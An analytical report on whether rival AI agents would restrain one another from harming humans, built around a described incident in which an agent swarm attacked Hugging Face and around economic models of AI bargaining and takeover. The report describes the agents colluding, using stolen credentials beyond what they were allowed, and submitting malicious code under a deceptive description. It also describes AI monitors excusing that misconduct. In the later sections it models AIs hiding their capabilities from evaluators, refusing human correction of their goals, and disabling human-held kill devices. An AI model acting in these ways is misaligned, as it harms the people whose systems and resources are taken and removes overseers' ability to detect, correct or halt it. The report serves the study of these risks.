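The agents policed one another when their own projects were at risk. They invented orders to hold or stop work, named owners for shared tasks, and let others veto plans. When one agent found its work overwritten, it wanted to restore the work and post a veto. After a case of mistaken identity, some agents began signing their messages cryptographically so that others could check who had sent them. Agents also pressed reluctant colleagues to keep their promises. Several had agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own chances of passing the test, and when one of them hesitated, another urged it to honour its commitment because the results would help hundreds of others.

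These rules did not always work. One agent announced a risky plan, allowed only about 40 seconds for objections, and treated silence as approval. Still, within four days the agents had developed several of the tools that a pact would need, including commitments, ways to verify identity and some pressure on those who broke their word. They used almost none of this to protect Hugging Face. One agent decided that it could use some stolen credentials elsewhere because the board had not forbidden it. This resembles the collusion between A and B at humans' expense.

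The enforcement condition helps explain why. METR found that, of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 hoped to access the scorer or learn about it, and 89 hoped for solutions or records of earlier attempts. Only 21 gave helping their peers or building up the group as a reason. Most expected a share of whatever the attack uncovered, which corresponds to a large *b*. An agent that objected might have lost the board's help, so *c* was more than zero. Damage to Hugging Face did not directly harm the agents, so *D* was small. This is an inference, since METR did not analyse the incident in these terms.

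The attack led OpenAI to deactivate the experimental model behind about 95% of the agents, encrypt it and bar its own researchers from using it. An agent that cared about its model's survival would therefore have had a reason to stop the others. But a copy that only kept out of the attack would have lost just as much as the copies that took part. A penalty that falls on every copy gives an agent a reason to restrain the others only if it expects to succeed. A reward for the agent that raises the alarm, as Brin proposes, would not have this weakness.

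Cassel and colleagues point out that the agents, mostly copies of one model, might have seen the whole swarm as a single self, in which case they were not making sacrifices for others. One of the OpenAI researchers METR spoke to noted that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases. About 95% of the agents were copies of one OpenAI model, and the rest were copies of another, GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents from competing developers might have behaved differently.

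### An AI investigator

METR's investigation also happened to show how one AI model judges the misconduct of others. The transcripts were far too long for a few people to read, so the investigators had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol analyse them. They found that these copies often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying.

In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent-looking description. The AI analyst did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. METR asked a second AI analyst to review the case, and this analyst suggested that the first may have made the behaviour sound too worrying, because the agent had the board's approval. METR saw no sign that either analyst was lying, but an honest monitor that accepts an offender's excuses can be almost as unhelpful as a bribed one.

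Readers of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, a LessWrong post about the report, objected that the model used as analyst had also taken part in the attack. They also objected that the investigation covered only about a week of activity, that OpenAI could redact the report, and that METR could not run experiments on the main model. One reader asked whether METR could have used models from other companies. If a rival developer's model had described the same transcripts more harshly, the analyst's leniency would look more like favouritism than poor judgement.

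These limits matter most for claims about what the agents did not do. A lenient analyst might have missed deception or made the agents' reasons sound better than they were. It is less likely to have missed many attempts to alert humans, since those would have reflected well on the agents.

### How to test the link directly

None of these agents had a reason to think that harm to humans would put its own security at risk. An experiment would have to give agents that reason and then test whether they act on it. The following design is original to this report.

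Suppose three agents from different developers, A, B and C, each have 100 units of computing time, which they need to finish their tasks. A fourth party owns 20 units but cannot defend itself or do anything useful for the others. A can take those units. B can then use 4 of its own units to make A return them, or accept 2 units from A in return for doing nothing. C watches and is strong enough to rob B afterwards.

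In the simplest version, the researchers decide how C behaves and tell B in advance. In half the games, letting A go unpunished raises by 10 percentage points the chance that C will take everything B has. B then loses 10 units on average by staying silent, more than the 6 it gives up by punishing. In the other half, the chance rises by only 1 point, and B does better to take the bribe. A selfish B would punish A only when the chance rises by 10 points, while a B that disliked theft for its own sake would punish about equally often in both cases.

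Developers train current models to care about people, so B might punish A out of concern for a human victim rather than for its own security. The researchers could test for this by describing the victim as a human in some games and as an idle AI account in others. If B punished A more often when the victim was human, whatever the danger to itself, that would be evidence of concern for humans. Only more frequent punishment when B was in danger would support the link. If B punished A in 35% of the dangerous games and 20% of the safe ones, about 140 games of each kind would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

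This version would show only whether B understands its own interests once someone has explained them. The precedent argument depends on a stronger claim, that other agents become more dangerous to one another when a robbery of humans goes unpunished. To test that, the researchers would let C act freely too. They would then compare how often C robbed B after A had robbed the fourth party and gone unpunished with how often C robbed B when A had robbed nobody. They could also ask B beforehand how likely it thought an attack was.

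The most important comparison would again be between victims. If C became more willing to rob B after seeing A rob an idle AI account, but not after seeing A rob a human, the agents would be treating humans like the hen in Yudkowsky and Soares's example. If both robberies had the same effect on C, that would be the first direct evidence from AI agents for Hanson and Assadi's view.

The result would also depend on whether the agents cared about losing computing time. The Hugging Face agents went to great lengths to pass their tests, which suggests that agents could care about losing the ability to finish a task, though some gave it up for the group. Agents might also behave well because they recognised the game as a test. Researchers could make that less likely by placing the choice inside ordinary work, such as sharing a computer, and never mentioning punishment or precedent. They could then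 raise A's bribe from 2 units to 5, 10 and 15 to find how large it must be before B stops protecting the victim.

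## Whether the link holds once agents no longer need humans

The fourth party in that experiment owns something the agents want but can do nothing for them. Humans would start out in a better position. As long as AI agents need people to mine ore, repair power lines or staff factories, B has an ordinary commercial reason to object when A kills them. The links are supposed to work without that reason. To see whether they would, one can split *D*, B's loss from letting the harm pass, into two parts:

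*D* = *U* + *S*.

*U* is the value of what the victims would have kept supplying to B. *S* is what B loses because the treatment of the victims makes B less safe. This split is an inference from the enforcement condition.

Suppose *U* is 8 and *S* is 5, so *D*, their sum, is 13. B would lose 6 units by punishing A, and A has offered B a bribe of 5 units not to. B punishes A because *D* exceeds the total of 11. If machines then take over everything that people did for B, *U* falls to zero and B takes the bribe, unless *S* alone exceeds 11. The link fails well before that point, because B stops punishing once *U* has fallen to 6, when people have lost only a quarter of their value to it.

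While *U* is large, B's conduct reveals little about *S*. An agent might punish every attack on humans for thirty years solely to protect its suppliers, and nobody would know its motive until it no longer needed them.

*U* may also be smaller than it looks. Mohseni shows that if an AI can buy the same input from several identical groups of people, competition pushes each group's payment down to what the group would get without a deal. This suggests that B would lose little if A killed the members of one such group, because B could hire the others. B might be able to replace almost any particular town even if it could not do without humanity as a whole.

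### How much leverage humans need

Mohseni's model gives a condition for how long being useful can protect people from an AI that does not care about them. Humans and the AI divide one unit of resources, and the outcome depends on three quantities. The first, *x*ₕ, is the share that would leave humans as well off as they were before AI. The second, θ, is the AI's independence, the fraction of its full productivity that it keeps without human cooperation. The third, γ, is what the AI loses if bargaining fails, as a fraction of what it could produce with all the resources at full productivity.

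A deal that the AI prefers to a breakdown, and that leaves humans better off than before AI, can exist only if

*x*ₕ < 1 − θ + γ.

The right-hand side is human leverage. Without human cooperation the AI loses 1 − θ of its productivity, and it loses a further γ in a conflict. It will not give up a share larger than the sum of these losses. The AI's capability does not appear, because greater capability raises its output by the same proportion with or without human help.

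If the AI is fully independent, θ is 1 and the condition simplifies to *x*ₕ < γ. An AI that leaves humans a share *x* keeps 1 − *x* of its potential output, while a breakdown would leave it with 1 − γ, so it accepts only if *x* is smaller than γ.

To calculate *x*ₕ, Mohseni assumes that a share *x* gives humans a welfare of 1 − e^(−*sx*), where *s* is how productive the resources are in human hands. Before AI, humans had everything and *s* was 1. They are as well off as before when *s* × *x* equals 1, so *x*ₕ is 1/*s*. If AI makes the resources ten times as productive, humans need a tenth of them. The table shows *x*ₕ for three levels of productivity, on the assumption that people can do their work on the share shown.

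| Productivity in human hands | Share humans need | Independence at which usefulness alone stops protecting them | Cost of conflict needed at full independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 33% | 67% | more than 33% of output |
| 10 times | 10% | 90% | more than 10% of output |
| 100 times | 1% | 99% | more than 1% of output |

Meeting the condition makes a good deal possible, but humans may still get a bad one. Bargaining guarantees each side only what it would have if the talks broke down, and that can be less than humans had before AI. An AI with enough bargaining power gives people just enough to keep them working. In a path that Mohseni computes with threefold productivity, usefulness could in principle protect humans until the AI is 67% independent, but it stops protecting them at about 34% because the AI's bargaining power also grows. Mohseni also solved the model at more than 16,000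 combinations of settings. With the cost of conflict set to zero, a good deal was possible in 62% of them, but an AI that did not care about humans agreed to one in only 37%. He warns that these figures reflect the ranges he chose and are not probabilities.

Competition between rival AIs would raise the price of human work, but only up to a 1 − θ share of the resources, where θ is the AIs' independence from humans. At 90% independence, they would offer humans at most a tenth of the resources, and at full independence they would offer nothing. Mohseni compares this to horses and mules in the United States, which lost most of their population after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. Competition among the many farmers didn't help the animals because none of the farmers needed them.

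### Costs that rivals could impose

The remaining factor is how much the AI would lose in a conflict. If humans have to inflict that loss themselves, it will probably shrink relative to what the AI can produce. Suppose people could destroy 20 units of an AI's output. That is 20% of the total when the AI produces 100 units, but only 2% when it produces 1,000. If humans need a tenth of the resources, their threat is no longer enough to secure that share once the AI's output reaches 200 units.

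The algebra doesn't require humans to inflict the loss that deters A. This suggests that a rival, B, could do it instead, and that B's threat would keep up better with A's growth. If B's weapons improve as fast as A's economy grows, B may always be able to destroy a fifth of A's output. A would then have to expect B to respond at least half the time, since 0.5 × 20% is the 10% share that humans need. This is the same deterrence condition, with A's gain and expected loss both written as fractions of its output. Humans may need far less if the aim is only to keep them alive. For a share of 1%, a 5% chance of a response would be enough.

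But stronger weapons don't necessarily give B more reason to use them on humans' behalf. Greater wealth would raise *S*, because B would have more to lose from a bad precedent. An extra percentage point of danger means an expected loss of 5 units when B owns 500 and 11 when it owns 1,100. But the threshold would also rise, because a war between stronger agents destroys more and A can offer larger bribes. If everything grows tenfold, *S* is 50 and the threshold is 110, so B still does nothing. Growth in capability helps humans only if B's fear for itself grows faster than the sum of its losses from fighting and the bribe.

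Mohseni thinks law does not fill the gap, because binding institutions only move the alignment question to the enforcer, unless the constraint is built into the AI itself, which is a form of alignment. A link depends on a possibility he leaves out, that an enforcer might protect humans out of fear for itself even though it does not care about them. His condition allows for such an enforcer as part of γ, but whether one would exist depends on *S*, which his model does not include.

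### Fleeing to a rival

Thompson (2025) reaches a more optimistic conclusion about rivals in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*. The paper models a superintelligence that wants zinc owned by humans, is too strong for any government to punish, and gives no weight to human welfare. Equally strong superintelligences operate nearby, and each can rob only the people in its own area. In every round, the local superintelligence can trade for zinc, take all of it, or "skim", taking little enough that people prefer to stay. If it takes everything, people flee to a rival that takes less and bring their ability to produce zinc with them.

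The local superintelligence skims if it is patient enough. Suppose taking everything yields 10 units now and 2 in each later round, after people have fled, while skimming yields 6 in every round. Compared with skimming, taking everything yields 4 more units now and 4 fewer in each later round. The superintelligence therefore skims if its discount factor is at least one half.

In this case, rivals protect people entirely through *U*, without punishing anyone. The rival takes people in because it can take a share of what they will produce, and the local superintelligence holds back because it would otherwise lose their future output.

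A small extension of Thompson's model shows what happens as that output shrinks. In the original model, everything worth stealing is something people keep producing. Suppose they also live on land worth 10 units to A. Let *y* be their yearly output, and let A's discount factor be 0.9. Skimming 60% of the output forever is worth 6*y* to A. Seizing the land along with one year's output, and then collecting 20% a year from whoever remains, is worth 10 + 2.8*y*. A prefers to skim only while *y* is above about 3.1. Below that, A prefers to seize the land even though people still produce something. If they produce nothing, B has no reason to admit refugees either, since they would need land and energy from B and give it nothing back.

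Thompson's two further cases also depend on humans producing something the AI wants. A superintelligence without rivals may tax people moderately so that they keep producing. One that will deal with them only once may have to pay in advance, because people can refuse to produce anything worth stealing. He accepts that the same logic covers slavery, in which a patient owner would provide food, healthcare and education to the extent that they raised output. Under this logic, an owner has no reason to feed people whose output it does not want.

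A self-sufficient superintelligence, which he treats separately, would have little reason to steal, but its activities might do great damage as a side effect, for instance through pollution. He suggests that humans could pay it to do less damage. They would need to have something the AI wants, though, and an AI that no government can punish could simply take it.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein acknowledge a similar limit to their case for trade. Their argument excludes AIs so powerful that they need nothing from humans and risk nothing by attacking them. Humans could still sell resources such as land to weaker AIs, but this would protect humans only until the AIs owned those resources. After that, trade would protect them only if their labour was worth buying.

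Salib and Goldstein argue that AIs could benefit from trading with humans for a long time, even if AIs become better at every job. Suppose an AI wants to find as many prime numbers as possible but is short of computer chips. Every chip it uses to steer a repair robot is one it can't use to search for primes, so it might do better to pay a person to maintain its servers. Economists call this comparative advantage, and it does not disappear as the AI improves. But the argument depends on which resource is scarce. People can live without AI chips but not without energy. If energy is scarce, Salib and Goldstein expect the AI to seize the power supply and let humans starve.

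Mohseni replies that comparative advantage shows only that humans add something to an AI's output. For the AI to gain from keeping them, they must add more than the share of resources they need. If human work raises the AI's output by 2% and people need a tenth of the resources to live as well as before, the AI does better without them.

Salib and Goldstein suggest that the law could preserve the value of human labour by forbidding AIs from improving at jobs that people still do better. But if several AI agents are rivals, each would gain by secretly breaking such a rule, and any that obeyed it would fall behind those that didn't.

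### Acting before the link lapses

Salib and Goldstein also describe an AI that cooperates while it is weak, grows rich through trade, and attacks once it is strong enough to win. They discuss this as the way giving AIs rights could make things worse. If several agents all expect such a day to come, they may act before it does.

Suppose everyone knows that in eight years machines will replace the last human work that B relies on. Until then, humans supply B with 1 unit a year, so *U* is 8 today. With *S* at 5 and a threshold of 11, B will punish as long as more than six years of supply remain. Humans therefore appear safe for another two years.

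But B can work this out, so it expects A to attack in two years. Protecting humans today then secures only two more years of supply, worth 2. Since 2 + 5 is less than 11, B has no reason to punish A even now. A can work this out as well, so it has no reason to wait. The link therefore fails now rather than in two years, just as cooperation breaks down from the start in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known last round. Applying that result to humans and AI agents is an inference.

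*S* can unravel too. Suppose all the agents expect that, from a certain date, attacks on humans will no longer count as a sign of how agents treat one another. An unanswered attack shortly before that date can frighten B only for the short time that remains. If that is too little to make B punish the attacker, the link ends a little earlier, and the same reasoning applies to the new date. Agents would also have a reason to hurry, because those that waited might lose the best land to the others.

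An uncertain date can prevent this. Suppose that each year there is a 10% chance that machines replace the work B needs, however long that work has lasted so far. B can then always expect about ten more years of supply, so *U* stays at 10 and *D* at 15, and B never reaches a point at which it would stop punishing. This works only if the yearly chance is below one in six. At 20%, *U* would be only 5 and *D* would be 10, just short of the threshold.

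Real progress is unlikely to be so random. Agents would watch one another's robots improve, and their estimates of the yearly chance would rise as the last human jobs disappeared. If everyone agreed that the chance would be above one in six from, say, 2060 onwards, 2060 would act as a known end date and the link would unravel backward from that year. Doubt about the exact date protects humans only if there is no year by which everyone is sure the link will have failed.

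The agents might keep one another in doubt by hiding what they can do. Mohseni models an AI that humans would halt if they knew how capable it was. Suppose continuing is worth *V* to the AI, and an evaluation would detect the concealment with probability η. If highly capable AIs are not too common, each one hides its ability, aligned or not, as long as it loses less than (1 − η) × *V* by hiding. With *V* at 10 and η at 0.3, it would accept a loss of up to 7 to look weaker than it is. If agents deceived one another in this way, B could not tell when A had stopped needing people, while A would know and could choose when to act on it.

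### When changing the rules is expensive

The unravelling would also stop if agents stood to lose a lot by changing conventions, and this defence fits Assadi's view best. He expects AIs to be "stuck with" the system of property rights inherited from human society, even once human labour is obsolete, provided that they would lose more than they gain by moving to another convention. Let *K* be what they would lose by moving, and *G* what they would take from humans. If *K* exceeds *G* at every future date, there is no last day from which the link could unravel, and it doesn't matter that humans have stopped being useful.

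The difficulty is keeping *K* above *G* at every future date. Suppose the economy is worth 1,000 units and humans own 2% of it, so *G* is 20. If excluding humans would cost the agents 50 in broken contracts and lost confidence, *K* is 50 and the agents leave them alone. If the economy grows tenfold and humans still own 2%, *G* is 200, and *K* must exceed 200 to protect them. The cost of lost confidence would probably grow with the economy, since it affects every owner, but the cost of negotiating a new rule would not.

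Foresight also makes a coordinated change easier. Sweden's parliament decided in 1963 that the country would switch from driving on the left to driving on the right, and everyone switched on the same morning in September 1967. A driver who switched alone would have caused a crash, but four years' notice and a fixed date let the whole country switch together. Agents might similarly announce decades ahead that human property titles would lapse on a certain day and that all other titles would stand. Rival agents lack a government like Sweden's to set the date, but a common enforcer could set it if they build one.

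Assadi's best answer to unravelling probably comes from his interview with Daniel Filan, where he argued that weaker AIs will become obsolete too and would want a rule that protects owners who no longer work. If another group always follows, there is no last round. This defence fails if the agents expect progress to stop at a best possible design. Agents of that final design would never become obsolete, so they could rob their predecessors without setting a precedent against themselves. Their predecessors would foresee this and have nothing to gain by sparing the generation before them. The same reasoning would apply to every earlier generation, including the one deciding whether to spare humans.

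So his claim holds only if no final generation is in sight, or if *K* stays above *G* even for a final generation. He doesn't estimate *K*, and his main evidence that *K* is large is War Communism, which is a poor guide to what happens when the victims produce nothing.

### Terms agreed while humans still have leverage

If protection is likely to fade, humans might try to settle the terms while the agents still depend on them. Mohseni models this in two periods. At the end of the first, humans can halt the change to a more capable and independent AI and keep their current deal. If they let it go ahead, they must accept whatever deal the stronger AI offers.

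Suppose that halting would leave humans with 4 units a year and the AI with 6. Going ahead would produce 100, but the AI would then leave humans only 1, so humans halt. Both sides would be better off than under a halt if humans received 10 and the AI 90. The AI would promise this today, but once it is stronger it has no reason to keep the promise. Mohseni proves that if the AI can commit in the first period to giving humans a later share, humans never halt when going ahead could have benefited both.

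If an AI cared enough about humans, the promise would in principle be unnecessary, but moderate care can make matters worse. In one of Mohseni's numerical examples, humans halt wastefully in 65% of the possible later situations if the AI does not care about them at all. If it gives human welfare a weight of 0.8 out of 1, that share rises to 86%, because humans' existing deal is better and so they have more to lose. The waste disappears only above a weight of about 0.995.

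Mohseni names two difficulties with any binding arrangement. It must constrain an AI that may later be able to outthink whoever enforces it, and its terms are themselves a bargain that reflects how strong each side is at the time. He concludes that humans should build such arrangements before they lose their leverage. They must also know when they are about to lose it, which is hard to judge if capable AIs hide their abilities.

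With several agents, humans could use their early leverage to shape the pact between A and B, although this goes beyond Mohseni's model. They might refuse to help either agent unless the two wrote human safety into the same agreement, inspections and penalties that protect them from each other. To drop humans later, A and B would have to reopen the terms that kept peace between them, and each might fear what the other would ask for. This arrangement would raise *K*, but two agents that trusted each other could still delete the clause protecting humans and leave the rest alone.

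### Sanctions that humans keep for themselves

Humans could also keep a threat of their own. Salib and Goldstein point out that the threat need not be reliable, because a switch that only might shut down a dangerous AI still makes an attack riskier for the AI. They also suggest a "dead hand", an automatic system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips in an emergency. This would hurt AIs badly, while people could go on using ordinary computers. They describe these ideas as sketches.

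By Mohseni's reasoning, if a device works half the time and destroys 30% of an AI's output when it does, the AI's expected loss is 15%. That is enough to protect humans who need a tenth of the resources, even if the AI doesn't need humans at all. But the agents would have good reason to move their factories out of the device's reach. If four-fifths of their production were beyond it, the expected loss would fall to 3%.

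Such a device could also create a link that does not depend on humans being useful. This is an inference, since Salib and Goldstein treat AIs as a single party. If A attacks humans and the dead hand stops chip production everywhere, B also suffers. Suppose B would expect to lose 7 units. *U* is zero and *S* is still 5, but *D* is now 12, so B punishes A, provided that doing so early enough keeps the device from going off.

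A and B might instead cooperate to disarm the device. They would share that interest even if they agreed on nothing else, and B might attack the device first, because it puts B at risk for something that A does. The device would work best if it were very hard to find or disable, and if the agents believed that it would never go off by mistake.

Whoever controlled what an AI depends on would also have power over other people. Mohseni observes that leverage over AI belongs to those who control what the AI cannot get elsewhere. In one of his examples, that group is an elite of 5% of the population. Even if the AI gives human welfare no weight, the elite stays better off than before AI until the AI is 92% independent. Everyone else needs the AI to give human welfare a weight of 0.81 when it is only half independent. The gap arises because Mohseni assumes the rest of the population has less bargaining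 power and more to lose from a conflict. If they had the elite's advantages, they too could do without that weight when the AI is half independent.

### Agents that are easily satisfied

The threat to humans would be much smaller if the agents did not want everything. Matthew Barnett (2024), in *Consider granting AIs freedom*, argues for giving AIs legal rights so that they can pursue their goals openly. In what appears to be his own reply to a critic below the post, he expects that under suitable laws most unaligned agents would have "no compelling instrumental reason to harm humans". An AI that wants paperclips can buy them, whereas theft or violence might get it imprisoned or shut down.

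His example involves an AI of roughly human ability, which others can still catch and punish. The critic responds with an AI that could double its wealth by secretly starting a pandemic, but has a 40% chance of being caught and losing everything. Its expected wealth if it tries is 0.6 × 2, or 1.2 times what it has now, so it goes ahead. The critic adds that AIs do not get sick, and that a recession would deter them only while human work still mattered to the economy.

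That calculation assumes that the AI values the second half of its fortune as much as the first. If it already has everything its goal requires, doubling its wealth gains it nothing, and even a tiny chance of being caught is a reason to leave people alone. Mohseni credits Barnett with a similar argument, that satisfying humans takes few resources, so an AI with a bounded goal has little reason to harm them. Mohseni accepts this argument for humans who care only about consumption.

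Easily satisfied agents would also make the links stronger. A's gain *g* in the deterrence condition would be close to zero, so almost any expected punishment would be enough. B would be hard to bribe because it has no use for a share of the proceeds. In the example at the start, where *U* has fallen to zero and *S* is 5, removing the bribe of 5 lowers the threshold from 11 to 6. B would still fall one unit short, but A would have so little to gain that a small doubt about B's response might restrain it.

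Whether enough is left for humans then depends on how many agents there are and what they want. If A and B can each use 40% of all resources, 20% is left, which is twice what humans need if they can get ten times as much out of resources as before. A third agent like A and B would bring the total to 120%. A single agent with an unlimited goal would take whatever the others left, and if agents spread in proportion to what they keep, it would outgrow them. The links also depend on the agents being rivals, and a rival that needs very little for its goal may still want every available power station to defend itself.

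Growth alone does not solve this. It lets humans live on fewer resources, but an AI with an unlimited goal still loses something by keeping them. In Mohseni's model, growth reduces how much such an AI must care about humans to keep them. If its capability is 100 and resources are 10 times as productive in human hands as before AI, an independent AI with all the bargaining power must give human welfare a weight of about 0.96. If they are 100 times as productive, the weight is about 0.73, and it stays there if capability and human productivity rise together. The exact figures depend on his units of welfare. He doubts that human productivity can keep pace for ever, because people will always need some land, food and energy.

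He also considers people who want both to consume and to be able to correct the AI. Let *c* be the weight they put on that control, and ρ the chance that they would use full control to change the AI's goal. Suppose the AI has all the bargaining power and its goal is fully met, which is worth 1 to it. It will then accept human oversight only if it gives human welfare a weight of at least ρ/(ρ + *c*). With *c* at 0.5, the minimum is about 0.17 when ρ is 0.1, and 0.5 when ρ is 0.5. The better the oversight works, the more the AI has to care about people to accept it. An agent with a modest goal might let people live comfortably indefinitely and still refuse to let them change that goal.
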